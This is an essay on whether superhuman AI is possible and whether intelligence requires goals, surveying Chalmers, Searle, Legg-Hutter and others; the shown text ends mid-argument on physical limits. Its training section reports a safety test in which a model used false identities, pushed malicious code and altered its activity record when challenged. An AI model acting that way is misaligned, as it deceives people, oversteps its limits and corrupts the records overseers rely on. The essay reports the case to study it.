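# Whether greater-than-human intelligence is possible, and whether it requires intentions or goals

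## The two questions and the terms they depend on

Greater-than-human intelligence is intelligence above that of the most intelligent human. Philosophers and computer scientists have argued about it since the early years of electronic computing. Most of the argument concerns whether anything can be more intelligent than a person and, if so, whether it must also have thoughts, intentions or goals of its own.

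People ask the two questions together because fears about advanced artificial intelligence (AI) usually draw on both. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician I. J. Good (1966) argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, which would lead to an "intelligence explosion". The philosopher John Searle, reviewing Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* in 2014, replied to such fears that a machine without real motives cannot turn on anyone. Hibbard (2014) quotes and disputes this passage in *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can't Know"*. Good's argument also depends on motives, though less obviously. When the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) set it out premise by premise in *The Singularity*, he had to add that nothing stops intelligent systems from using their capacities, and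 he listed disinclination among the things that might. A machine able to design its successor will do so only if it, or somebody in charge of it, has a reason to.

Alan Turing raised this worry in 1951, before Good's essay. He said that a thinking machine might think more intelligently than people do, and that people would feel "greatly humbled" even if they could still turn off the power. *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, by the computer scientist Yorick Wilks (2019), quotes the warning. Good expected an ultraintelligent machine before the end of the twentieth century. He called it the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough" to tell them how to keep it under control. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, thought Good had given that condition too little attention. Vinge expected superhuman intelligence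 between 2005 and 2030 and denied that it would be anyone's tool. One of his routes to it was the development of computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent, two properties that may or may not go together.

### Intelligence as performance and as a mental capacity

"Intelligence" has two senses in this debate. In the first, it means successful behaviour. John McCarthy, a founder of AI research, defined it as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world. The philosopher Christian List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, similarly defines artificial intelligence by the cognitive tasks a system can perform and the ways it can deal with its surroundings, regardless of the underlying technology. In the second sense, intelligence is a mental capacity that requires understanding and perhaps consciousness, and correct answers are at most evidence for it.

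Chalmers stipulates the behavioural sense, measuring intelligence wholly by a system's outputs and its dispositions to produce them. He distinguishes three levels. "AI" is artificial intelligence at least equal to an average human's, "AI+" exceeds the most intelligent human, and "AI++", or superintelligence, exceeds the most intelligent human by at least as much as that human exceeds a mouse. Bostrom, whom Wilks quotes, defines a superintelligence as one that greatly outperforms the best human minds across many very general domains. Wilks points out that without the requirement of breadth, any program that beats people at arithmetic or chess would qualify. All such definitions assume that the intelligence of very different systems can be compared. Some formal measures attempt this comparison, such as the Legg-Hutter score, which averages a system's reward over all computable environments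 and gives simpler ones more weight.

Some of the disagreement over the first question is only about what "intelligence" means. In the 2014 review Searle denied that superintelligent computers would literally have any intelligence, by which he meant the mental capacity. He had never denied that computers could perform as if they had it. In his best-known article, *Minds, brains, and programs* (1980), he allowed that a system could match the inputs and outputs of a native Chinese speaker without understanding any Chinese, and he gave his desk adding machine as a simpler example of ability without understanding. So he could consistently accept that a machine outperformed every living person at every task and still hold that nothing was more intelligent than a person. Chalmers prefers the behavioural sense on practical grounds, because systems with apparently superintelligent outputs would transform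 the rest of the world whether or not they were truly conscious or intelligent. That seems the right choice for questions about danger, but it leaves the second question entirely open, because a definition in terms of outputs doesn't specify what produces them.

### Intentionality and the intentional stance

Searle thinks the adding machine lacks intentionality. Philosophers use this word for the property of being about something, as a belief may be about rain or a desire may be for food. Searle defines intentionality as the feature of certain mental states by which they are directed at objects and states of affairs in the world, and he notes that a vague anxiety with no object does not have it. Intending to do something is only one case of intentionality, despite the similar name. A system could in principle have beliefs about the world, and so have full intentionality, without wanting anything.

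Intentionality may be original or derived. A state has original intentionality when it is about something without needing an outside interpreter. A blue line on a map has only derived intentionality. It stands for a river because people read it that way. Searle says the same of computers, writing that whatever intentionality they appear to have is solely in the minds of the people who program them, type the input and interpret the output.

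Arguments about corporations have long used a related distinction. Fourie (2026), in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, recounts the philosopher Manuel Velasquez's view that individual people have intrinsic intentionality and groups have it only "as if". Sometimes an observer attributes intentions to a company by analogy with a human being, or the law requires everyone to treat the company as though it had them. The legal practice matters here because a court can hold a company to a contract without first deciding whether the company has a mind.

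The philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance" is a method of predicting behavior. The observer treats a system as a rational agent, works out which beliefs and desires it ought to have given its position and purpose, and predicts that it will act to satisfy those desires in light of those beliefs. For Dennett, any system for which this method yields many accurate predictions is by definition an intentional system, and there is no deeper fact to discover.

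Critics think Dennett's account makes it too easy for a system to count as having a mind. Searle had complained in 1980 that if the difference between mental and non-mental depends on the observer, an observer could treat hurricanes as having minds and people as lacking them. List, who is sympathetic to Dennett, agrees that many readers will think the account relies too heavily on the interpreter. Fourie reports that List, in his work on groups, requires an intentional agent to have states that represent how things are, states that represent how it would like things to be, and a capacity to act on both. List considers such agency real when the best available theories could not make sense of a system's behaviour without it. This test is stricter than asking whether treating the system as an agent helps predict its behaviour, but it still doesn't require the system to feel anything.

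### Three grades of having a goal

"Goal" is as hard to define as "intelligence", and much of the second question depends on how much the word has to mean. In the weakest sense, it means goal-directed behaviour: the system steers towards an outcome and adjusts when obstacles appear. A standing goal is more demanding, because the system must hold an aim internally and keep it across tasks and situations rather than take a new one from each request. Wilks objects to Bostrom that a superintelligence might revise its final goals as people do. A standing goal need not be permanent, though, and one that is open to revision can still govern conduct for years. The most demanding sense is a desire of the system's own, with original intentionality, meaning that it is about the outcome whether or not anyone interprets it that way.

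A thermostat reaches little more than the weakest grade. It runs the heating for longer if someone opens a window, but it has no other way to warm the room if the boiler fails. Its dial stores a target that persists, but with only one task and one response, it has no variety of situations across which to keep an aim. McCarthy nevertheless wrote that machines as simple as thermostats can be said to have beliefs. Searle replied that real beliefs can be true or false of the world, strong or weak, anxious or secure, and that anyone who thinks about it for a minute will see that a thermostat has nothing of the kind. He added that if McCarthy were right, the study of AI would have lost its subject, which was to find out what separates minds from thermostats and livers.

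A conventional chess program searches through possible moves and replies, scores each resulting position, and plays the move that leads to the best score it can force. This is flexible steering, because the program finds a way round the obstacles its opponent creates. A spectator who adopts the intentional stance ("it wants to protect its queen") will often predict the next move. The program also has a standing goal, since the same scoring rule applies to every position in every game. But the score covers only the position on the board, not the power supply, so the program does nothing to prevent anyone from switching it off, and few people would say it has a desire of its own.

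A person has goals of all three grades. Someone saving for a house changes plans when the rent goes up, keeps the aim from one job to the next, and wants the house regardless of what an observer thinks. But even a person can have a goal of one grade without another. A sleepwalker may get around the furniture and out of the front door, yet List notes that judges do not treat harm done in that state as they treat a premeditated crime.

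### How developers train a language model

Language models are the difficult case, and the difficulty begins with how developers make them. A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. It takes in text and assigns a probability to every word, or fragment of a word, that might come next. The numbers start out random, so the early predictions are random too.

In the first and longest stage of training, a program goes through an enormous body of text and compares the model's prediction at each point with the word that follows. It computes a penalty, normally the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct word. A probability of one half gives a penalty of about 0.7, and a probability of one in a hundred gives about 4.6. The program then shifts all the model's adjustable numbers very slightly in the direction that would have reduced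 the penalty. After trillions of these steps the model predicts well, which requires it to have learned grammar, a great many facts and something of how people reason in writing. It can continue a recipe, a proof or a villain's speech equally readily. This stage does not reward the model for affecting anything outside the text.

Developers then usually train the model on examples of helpful answers, and after that they apply reinforcement learning. The model makes many attempts at a task, such as solving a mathematics problem or repairing a piece of software. A scoring procedure rates each attempt, which may involve checking the answer, running the software, or using the judgement of people or of another model. The training program then adjusts the numbers to make the choices in high-scoring attempts more probable and those in low-scoring attempts less probable. The score is called the reward,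 which is misleading because the model need not receive or enjoy anything. The score determines which behaviour the training program strengthens. When an attempt runs to hundreds of steps, the program strengthens whatever inside the model kept the work on course to the end. This could be an internal representation of the goal or a large stock of habits that happen to produce the same result, and the reward alone does not distinguish them.

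The second stage bears on Wilks's 2019 objection to Bostrom's arguments. Wilks wrote that they assume an AI centred on inference and possibly malign goals, a combination that was far less central in the AI of big data and machine learning. The objection applies strongly to a system that has only learned to predict text, but less so to a model that developers have then trained, by reward, to finish long tasks.

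Such a model shows goal-directed behaviour. When it is given a faulty program and can run code, it tries a repair, reads the error message and tries something else. Fourie describes a more troubling case from the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute, which tested Anthropic's model Mythos 5 on a cyber-security task. The model invented several false identities, tried to persuade a software maintainer to approve malicious code, and altered the record of its earlier activity when challenged. The test shows that the model pursued an assigned goal resourcefully, but not that it had a goal of its own before the test or kept one afterwards.

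Whether language models have standing goals therefore depends on what training leaves inside them, which can't be determined from their behaviour in one task. Most of what they pursue comes from the current request, though training may also leave tendencies that persist across requests. Theories differ on whether language models have desires of their own. Searle would say no, since he argued in 1980 that running a program is never sufficient for intentionality. Enactivists, who ground agency in the organisation of living things, also say no. According to Fourie, they require an agent to draw its own boundary, have norms that come from its own conditions of existence, and actively regulate its dealings with its environment. Xabier Barandiaran and Lola Almendros applied these conditions and concluded that current language models are not agents. List would ask whether the best explanation of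 a model's behaviour treats it as an agent, and the answer could change between this year's model and next year's.

### Three readings of "requires"

The word "requires" is also ambiguous in the claim that intelligence requires goals. On one reading, the claim is true by definition. If intelligence is the ability to achieve goals, as McCarthy defined it, then a system can show intelligence only in relation to some goal, and the Legg-Hutter score builds in a similar link through reward. But the goal may belong entirely to the examiner. A system that only answers questions, which writers on AI call an oracle, can score well on the questioner's aims and have no standing goal. If intelligence instead means the mental capacity, the definition implies that an intelligent system has states that are about something, since understanding is such a state. But it implies only thoughts, not desires. Nor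 can a definition settle what a machine will do, since refusing to call a system "intelligent" does not change its behaviour.

The requirement can also be read as a claim about mechanism, that no process could reach superhuman performance on hard, open-ended work without holding goals internally, because such work involves choosing what to find out, setting intermediate goals and noticing when a plan has failed. This is a claim about what is possible in engineering, so one working counterexample would refute it. The claim also needs to specify how long a goal must last. Requiring a mechanism to hold a goal until a task is done is weaker than requiring it to carry that goal into the next task, and arguments for the weaker requirement are sometimes presented as arguments for the stronger one.

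The remaining reading is that superhuman systems without standing goals are perhaps possible, but that people will build systems with such goals because they are more useful or more profitable. Vinge argued in this way about safety rules. He thought that rules strict enough to make a superhuman machine safe would also make it less able than an unrestricted one, so competition would favour the more dangerous design, and a law against such machines would only ensure that someone else got them first. Because his claim is about what competitors will choose to build, answering it would take evidence about costs, customers and the record of regulation, rather than a working oracle in a laboratory. Vinge offered little such evidence in 1993, beyond the general observation that every advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage.

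## Whether intelligence can be compared on one scale

Calling a machine more intelligent than every person means comparing machines with people, and the two are good at very different things. The best-known attempt to define such comparisons mathematically is *Universal Intelligence* (2007), by the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter. They reviewed dozens of definitions of intelligence, mostly by psychologists, settled on "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and turned it into a formula.

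### The Legg-Hutter score

An agent, for this purpose, is anything that receives information and chooses actions. An environment is anything that responds to each action with an observation and a number, the reward. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, a player guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show and keeps the coins after a correct guess. With fair coins the best policy is always to guess one head. If the coins are biased, an intelligent player will notice after a while and guess differently. Almost any game, puzzle or job fits this pattern, and in each case the environment determines what counts as success. The score of an agent A is then:

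Score(A) = Σ 2^(−K(m)) × V(A, m), summed over all environments m

V(A, m) is A's expected total reward in environment m. Legg and Hutter admit only environments whose total reward never exceeds 1, so V lies between 0 and 1. The sum covers every such environment that a computer could simulate, including those that involve chance. K(m) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program for m, and each extra bit halves the environment's weight. An environment whose shortest program is ten bits long has a weight of 1/1024.

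The formula needs unequal weights because equal weights across infinitely many environments would not add up to a finite total. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight, citing Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. For example, an intelligent person asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 answers 10, although a more complicated formula produces the same four numbers and then 58. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses the link between intelligence and good decisions but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for these weights.

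The choice of weights can decide which of two agents is more intelligent. Suppose there are only three environments. Agent X earns 0.9 in the simplest and 0.1 in each of the others, while agent Y earns 0.6 in all three.

| Weights | Agent X | Agent Y | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 | 0.45 + 0.025 + 0.0125 = 0.4875 | 0.3 + 0.15 + 0.075 = 0.525 | Y |
| 1/2, 1/8, 1/16 | 0.45 + 0.0125 + 0.00625 ≈ 0.469 | 0.3 + 0.075 + 0.0375 ≈ 0.413 | X |

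The agents behave identically in both rows. The shortest programs are one, two and three bits long in the first row, and one, three and four bits long in the second. This difference can come solely from changing the programming language, or technically the "reference machine" that runs the programs.

Legg and Hutter knew that a different reference machine could change the ranking, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents as long as the machine was simple. Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that, without that restriction, any behaviour that a computer can carry out, even doing nothing, scores almost as high as any agent can on some reference machine. On such a machine, the shortest programs describe a world that gives normal rewards while the agent sticks to the favoured behaviour, but gives none forever after the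 first departure from it. Leike and Hutter call the machines in their proofs unnatural. They also report that nobody has found a satisfactory test of which machines are natural, so the score still depends on the choice of machine.

The choice of weights doesn't affect how two agents rank if one earns more than the other in every environment. An agent Z that earned 0.95 in all three toy environments would beat both X and Y, whichever programming language was used to set the weights. But no agent can beat another in all computable environments, as Leike and Hutter also showed. For any two agents that act differently, some environment leads up to the first point where their actions differ, then gives full reward forever to any agent that acts as the first one did and nothing to the rest. Another environment does the same for the second agent, so each outscores the other somewhere. "Better than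 humans at everything" can therefore only mean everything within some narrower set, such as the tasks that people have reason to care about.

The score also has practical faults. No program can compute K exactly, and Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, say that this makes it hard to build a usable test. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) objects that an agent's score depends almost entirely on environments that need programs of no more than 100 bits, although almost all environments need longer ones. Legg and Hutter rank Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion, below a very basic learner that keeps a table of which actions have brought rewards and usually repeats the best, arguing that Deep Blue could do only one thing. They don't know where a human would rank, and they suggest that people might not score much higher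 than some learning algorithms, since much of the brain is specialised for processing information from the human senses. So the formula gives "more intelligent" a definite meaning once someone has fixed the reference machine, and an ideal agent called AIXI would get the highest possible score, but it doesn't establish where humans fall on the scale.

### Thresholds for superintelligence

Writers who want a threshold have mostly set it by comparison with people. Chalmers's AI+ only has to rank above the most intelligent human, but his AI++ has to exceed that human by as much as the human exceeds a mouse. Suppose that a mouse scores 1 and the human 10. AI++ would then have to score 19 if the gap is measured by differences, or 100 if it is measured by ratios. Chalmers notes that rescaling the measure, for instance by taking logarithms, can make his argument for an intelligence explosion fail.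 He therefore restricts the argument to measures that roughly match people's intuitions about intelligence. That is reasonable, but people have had no systems far above the human level against which to check their intuitions.

Bostrom's definition does not specify how much a system must outperform the best human minds. *Superintelligence* describes three ways a system could meet it. A speed superintelligence does everything a human mind can do, but much faster. Bostrom imagines a simulated brain running at ten thousand times normal speed, which could write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. A collective superintelligence consists of many lesser minds organised so well that they far outperform any existing system. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter, in the way that people are smarter than chimpanzees. Even with a thousand times as long to think,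 a chimpanzee presumably could not prove a theorem. Bostrom suspects that each kind could eventually build the other two, so the differences would matter less over a long enough period.

These distinctions affect what counts as superintelligent. Chalmers stipulates that an increase in speed alone is not an increase in intelligence, so Bostrom's fast simulated brain would not qualify as AI+ if the original belonged to an average person. Groups also complicate the comparison. A large aircraft manufacturer can already design things that no individual could, and if a million copies of a program may count as one system, it seems fair to count a group of people as one too.

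*From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), defines levels of intelligence by performance across many tasks. It uses "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) for a system at about the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) must beat large groups of experts on virtually all tasks of human interest, which excludes programs that excel in a single field. More concretely, it must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on one problem for ten years with the technology of 2010, and it should need no more than about a tenth of the time. A group of that size is comparable to a specialised research field or a large corporation.

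The definition includes a date because human performance improves as people's tools do. Without a cut-off, the experts could in principle match any superintelligence by building one and giving it the problem. Genewein and colleagues take inspiration from the Legg-Hutter score but say they don't apply it literally. Their threshold requires only a list of tasks and a way to judge the results, not a unit of intelligence. It is also far higher than AI+. A system could surpass every living individual at every task and still do worse than ten thousand of them working together for a decade, so evidence that machines have reached AI+ is only weak evidence that they have reached this higher threshold.

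### The objection that intelligence is many abilities

The writer Kevin Kelly thinks all such thresholds start from a mistake. In *The AI Cargo Cult* (2017), he criticises technical people for picturing intelligence, as Bostrom's book does, as a single line with small animals near the bottom. On his website, The Technium, he concludes that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept because intelligence is not a single dimension.

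Psychologists have argued for a century about whether intelligence can be measured on one scale. Legg and Hutter's survey includes a theory with seven primary mental abilities and another with 120 categories. Charles Spearman, however, found that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on the others, and he explained the correlation by a general factor, g. Many psychologists now combine the two views in a hierarchy, with g at the top and more specialised abilities below it. But Kelly has a good case when it comes to machines, because g describes how abilities vary among humans. As Chalmers points out, the correlations need not hold in artificial systems, and we may not be able to infer anything about a machine's judgement of character from its skill at mathematics.

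His conclusion doesn't follow, though. If intelligence has many dimensions, some pairs of systems have no overall ranking, like agents X and Y before anyone has chosen the weights, but other pairs can still be ranked. A system that exceeded the best human in every ability on a long and varied list would be smarter than humans in any reasonable sense. Current AI systems don't fit this description well because their strengths are so uneven, but future systems could be different.

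Kelly's argument would be stronger if a gain in one dimension always meant a loss in another. Human minds do seem to face such trade-offs. *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive*, an essay replying to Kelly and the neuroscientist Erik Hoel, argues that the constraints on evolved brains need not limit artificial systems. A brain has to fit inside a skull and run on little energy, whereas a data centre can be expanded. Some trade-offs may apply to any system with finite resources, but the limit they impose need not be at the human level.

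Chalmers also shows how to state the argument for an intelligence explosion without mentioning intelligence. It needs only some specific capacity, which he calls G, such that systems with more of it are proportionately better at making systems with still more of it. Programming ability might be an example. If people can build a system with more G than they have, G should keep growing unless something intervenes. Any other capacity that rises with G, such as some kind of reasoning, will grow too. The drawback of this version is that each of these links becomes a separate factual question. Chalmers finds it more plausible that an explosion would increase the capacity to do science than the capacity to be happy. Still, someone worried about machines that can design weapons need only ask about that capacity and what it rises with, which doesn't require a single scale of intelligence.

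### Whether human intelligence is general

The computer scientist Yann LeCun holds that human intelligence is itself specialised, so "general intelligence" is a bad name for it. In December 2025 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), which LeCun co-wrote, recounts the exchange and responds to it. As the paper describes Hassabis's position, universal intelligence means acting well in all computable environments, which nobody claims people can do. General intelligence means being able to learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data, and on this view the human brain qualifies.

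Goldfeder and colleagues respond that people are capable of neither. Even if a brain with unlimited time and memory could learn any computable task, actual brains have little of either and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. People feel that their intelligence is general because they can't see their own blind spots. Their best example is Magnus Carlsen, who is probably the strongest human chess player ever, yet programs that easily beat him are not particularly hard to write. Goldfeder and colleagues conclude that Carlsen is good at chess only compared with other people, and that humans in general are bad at it.

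The two sides are closer than their tone suggests, since one describes a brain with unlimited resources and the other describes a brain with the resources it actually has. LeCun's position also doesn't count against greater-than-human intelligence. The chess example relies on a comparison between people and machines, and if evolution fitted human abilities to a narrow range of problems, there is more room to exceed them. Goldfeder and colleagues propose a standard called superhuman adaptable intelligence, which is the ability to learn to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and to learn useful tasks that humans can't do. They would measure it by how fast a system acquires new skills.

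This measure avoids the need to test a system on an endless list of finished skills. But one system may learn languages quickly and laboratory work slowly, while another does the reverse, so someone must still decide how much each task counts. Goldfeder and colleagues limit the tasks to those with "utility" but leave others to define utility, so the problem of weighting the tasks remains.

Goldfeder and colleagues reject one kind of superhuman system, the single generalist that is best at everything. They cite the "no free lunch" theorem, which says that no learning method works best on every problem, and argue that a system with finite energy does better by concentrating it on fewer tasks. They expect an AI that both predicts protein structures and folds laundry to lose to a specialist at each. The theorem supports this view less than it seems to, because it treats all possible problems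 as equally important, while the problems people care about are a small, highly structured subset. The energy argument is sounder. Yet they allow that a broad system could keep up by containing specialised parts and sending each task to the right one. Judged by its outputs, such a collection would be one system, and it could meet Bostrom's definition or DeepMind's without any part of it being a generalist.

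### Intelligence and power

In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) accept much of Kelly's complaint but argue that even a perfect measure of intelligence would measure the wrong thing. They think the effects of AI depend on power, by which they mean the ability to modify one's environment. People today have almost the same brains as people did before agriculture, but accumulated knowledge and tools let them alter the planet's climate. Modern humans are therefore already "superintelligent" compared with their distant ancestors, in the only sense that Narayanan and Kapoor consider relevant. They see AI as one more technology that extends what people can do.

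If they are right, the usual comparison between an unaided person and a machine is misleading, because people can use machines too. To account for this, Genewein and colleagues limited their experts to the technology of 2010. *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, a commentary on the essay, says the main disagreement is over whether a more capable system would be more dangerous. Those who fear superintelligence tend to assume that a more capable system will be more powerful, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor hold that institutions and incentives determine how much power a system gets. A brilliant system has very little power if it has no access to money, machinery or networks.

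One group can be more powerful than another without being more intelligent, but the essay's historical example also shows a connection between power and intelligence. Modern humans are more powerful than ancient ones because of their tools, and those tools exist in large part because humans are intelligent. Chimpanzees have had as long to develop metallurgy and haven't done so. A system that was better than people at inventing and using tools could gain power in the same way, if it had some opportunity to act.

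Whether AI merely extends human power also depends on what the human contributes. Genewein and colleagues consider, but set aside, an alternative definition of superintelligence, under which a system qualifies if it performs as well alone as with a large group of people. Until a system reaches that level, people still add something and it can fairly be called a tool. After that, they could still choose the task and benefit from the result, but their help would not improve the work. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that Narayanan's own expectations come close to this. On its reading of an interview with him, he expects chief executives to leave most or all of the big decisions in running a company to AI systems. The executive would keep the legal authority and could overrule the system, but would seldom have a good reason to if its judgement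 is reliably better.

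## Arguments that greater-than-human intelligence is possible

Chalmers's 2010 argument that machines will exceed human intelligence has three premises. The equivalence premise is that there will be AI, a system at least as intelligent as an average person. The extension premise is that AI will soon lead to AI+, a system more intelligent than the most intelligent human. The amplification premise is that AI+ will soon lead to AI++, a system far more intelligent than any human. Only the first two premises bear on whether anything can be more intelligent than a person. Someone could accept both and still think that progress would stop shortly afterwards.

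Chalmers allows centuries for the equivalence premise to come true and decades for each of the other two. Each premise also holds only "absent defeaters", where a defeater is anything that prevents intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war or an effective ban. These qualifications don't make the argument trivial, because the equivalence premise would still be false if people had the resources and the will, worked for centuries without a defeater, and could not build a machine that matched them.

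### Emulation and evolution

Chalmers supports the equivalence premise mainly by arguing that a brain could be emulated, which means simulating its internal processes closely enough to reproduce roughly the same behaviour. He reasons that the brain is a machine, in the sense of a complex system whose parts interact according to laws, and that people will eventually be able to emulate it. The emulation would be AI, because it would behave much as the person does and Chalmers measures intelligence by behaviour.

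Anyone who denies that the brain is a machine in this broad sense more or less has to believe in a non-physical mind that acts on the brain. Chalmers has some sympathy for dualism about consciousness but sees little evidence for this kind, though he doesn't consider the matter settled. Lucas and Penrose argue that no ordinary computer could match human thought. But Penrose still thinks the brain is a physical mechanism, and Chalmers replies that engineers could then build an artificial system that uses the same physical processes. Searle objects that an emulation would not understand anything, but this doesn't affect a premise about behaviour.

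It is more doubtful that people will be able to emulate the brain. Chalmers points out that a computer can simulate physical processes as closely as one likes. But simulating every molecule in a brain might take more computing power than anyone will ever have, so in practice the argument depends on whether a coarser simulation, perhaps of cells and their connections, is good enough. In a later reply to his critics, he guesses that scientists will simulate individual cells and their connections very well by the end of this century. He allows another century for whatever else matters inside neurons and in the brain's overall architecture, and a third for the body and its surroundings. He admits that these are not scientific estimates. Still, they put some pressure on opponents to explain why three centuries of work would fail, and to give a more specific reason than the brain's complexity.

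One of those critics, Igor Aleksander, objected that people could not design a superhuman system without complete knowledge of their own psychology. Emulation avoids this requirement, at least for reaching the human level. A team could in principle copy a brain without a theory of how it thinks, just as someone can copy out a page in a language they can't read. The team could develop the theory later by experimenting on the emulation.

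Evolution also provides an argument for the equivalence premise. It produced human-level intelligence without intelligence or foresight. People have both, so they should be able to produce it too, and much faster. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom object that our own history tells us little about how hard the process was. Even if intelligent life arose on only one suitable planet in a trillion, its members would look back on a history in which evolution succeeded. The intelligence of octopuses, which evolved separately from ours, is better evidence, because we would be here to observe octopuses even if they were unintelligent. Chalmers now gives the evolutionary argument a secondary role, which seems right if the question is how soon people could produce AI. But Shulman and Bostrom's objection weakens only the claim that intelligence is easy to produce, and a single case is enough to show that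 natural processes can produce it.

### Extendible methods

Chalmers calls a method "extendible" if people can easily improve it to produce more intelligent systems. If an extendible method produces human-level AI, AI+ follows almost by definition. The extension premise therefore depends on whether the method that first produces AI will be extendible, or will at least lead quickly to one that is.

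Not every method of creating human-level intelligence can be improved to create greater intelligence. Sexual reproduction creates human-level intelligence all the time, but parents can't improve the process to have more intelligent children, though genetic engineering might change this. Making a brain emulation more accurate only brings its performance closer to that of the original brain, so a perfect emulation of an average person is only as intelligent as an average person. Running it faster would not make it AI+ either, since Chalmers doesn't count speed as intelligence. Emulation would still help indirectly, because researchers could alter the copy, test whether it had improved, and undo the change if it hadn't, which nobody can do with a living brain.

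Machine learning looks much more extendible, because developers can improve the learning algorithm or run it for longer. The computer scientist Drew McDermott objected that no method is extendible without limit. Chalmers replies that the extension premise needs only a small, finite extension. He is right that a finite extension is enough, but it may not be so small. He defines AI as being as intelligent as an average person and AI+ as being more intelligent than the most intelligent person, so a method that stopped improving at the level of a good professional would satisfy the equivalence premise but not the extension premise. A system that learned only by imitating people might stall between those two levels, a possibility that Genewein and colleagues discuss as the "abstraction barrier". It is less clear why a system would stall there if it also learned from the results of its own attempts.

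Enhancing human brains could also produce AI+. Chalmers mentions genetic, pharmacological, surgical and educational methods, as well as implants. He defines greater-than-human intelligence relative to current humans and counts people with artificial parts in their cognitive systems as artificial, so a person with a sufficiently effective implant would be AI+. He expects such enhancement to be at best a first stage, since it would keep the brain's biological core, which has limits.

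### Whether humans are near a ceiling

Differences among people make it hard to believe that humans are already about as intelligent as anything can be, which is the simplest ground for rejecting the extension premise. Human brains share one basic design, yet some people can prove theorems that most others could not follow after years of study. If modest variations on a design make that much difference, it would be surprising if no larger change could produce something more intelligent than the smartest person. This doesn't prove that greater-than-human intelligence is possible, since runners also differ and there is still some speed that no human body can reach. But that limit comes from human bodies, and a motorcycle can exceed it.

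The limits on human brains likewise seem to come from biology. A baby's head has to pass through its mother's pelvis, which restricts the size of the skull. The brain already uses about a fifth of the body's energy at rest, and for most of human history that energy was hard to get. Neurons are also slow. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* gives their peak rate as about 200 signals a second, compared with about two billion cycles a second for a microprocessor, and says that nerve fibres carry signals at no more than 120 metres a second. A chip does far less in one cycle than a neuron does when it fires, which may depend on thousands of inputs, so the ratio of ten million doesn't mean that computers think ten million times faster. None of these limits comes from what intelligence itself requires.

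McDermott, who is sceptical about superintelligence, accepts that it would be surprising if the minimum intelligence needed for civilization were also the maximum possible. Humans built civilizations very recently by evolutionary standards, which suggests that their intelligence is closer to the minimum than to the maximum. Chalmers adds that mice, apes, ordinary people and Einstein may all be the same kind of computational system, with no sign that Einstein is near the upper limit.

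Chalmers thinks it unlikely that humans are at a local maximum of intelligence, another objection an opponent might raise. At a local maximum, any small change to a design makes it worse, even though better designs exist elsewhere. Chalmers's reason is that intelligent systems can vary in an enormous number of ways, and a small change in any of them could be an improvement. Designers can also start again from a quite different design without passing through the inferior ones in between, which evolution cannot do.

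### The advantages of digital systems

Genewein and colleagues list six advantages that digital systems have over biological ones, all of which grow as computers improve. Current language models can take in several books within seconds, and developers can speed up a model's internal processing with faster chips or more of them. Working memory can be far larger than a person's, and today's systems have already memorised large parts of the internet. A program can also move to a better computer, perhaps even while running.

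Copying and shared learning are probably the most important advantages of software over brains, because people have nothing like them. Training a scientist takes more than twenty years, and that training is lost when the scientist dies. A program's owner can copy everything it has learned to as many machines as are available to run it, or pause the program and restore it later. Copies can also learn from one another's experience without putting it into words. Each copy can calculate how its own experience would change its adjustable internal numbers, and all the copies can then apply the average of those changes.

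Digital systems have disadvantages too. Genewein and colleagues note that analogue computation might use less energy. They also cite the computer scientist Neil Lawrence's argument that people form deep concepts partly because they communicate so slowly, which forces them to work out what matters. Machines that exchange raw data may never need to do this. Training on human writing gives machines many human concepts anyway, but it is unclear whether this would teach them to form new ones.

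On balance, Genewein and colleagues consider it unlikely that AI will plateau at or near human intelligence, at least if collectives of AI systems are counted. This qualification matters because copying a system a million times produces much more work but doesn't make any copy more intelligent. A million average mathematicians might all miss an idea that one exceptional mathematician would have had. Greater speed and memory do more for an individual system, since it can try more ideas and keep more of a problem in view. For AI to stall exactly at the human level, the quality of its thinking would have to stop improving at a point set by human biology, and advantages such as speed and memory would have to add nothing.

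### What physics allows

Physics does limit computation, and it is possible to estimate how close the brain comes to one of the limits. The physicist Rolf Landauer showed in 1961 that erasing a bit of information releases a minimum amount of heat, equal to kT ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At body temperature, about 310 kelvin, this gives:

1.38 × 10^−23 × 310 × 0.693 ≈ 3 × 10^−21 joules per erased bit

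The brain runs on about 20 watts, or 20 joules a second. At the theoretical minimum energy per bit, that would be enough to erase about 7 × 10^21 bits every second.

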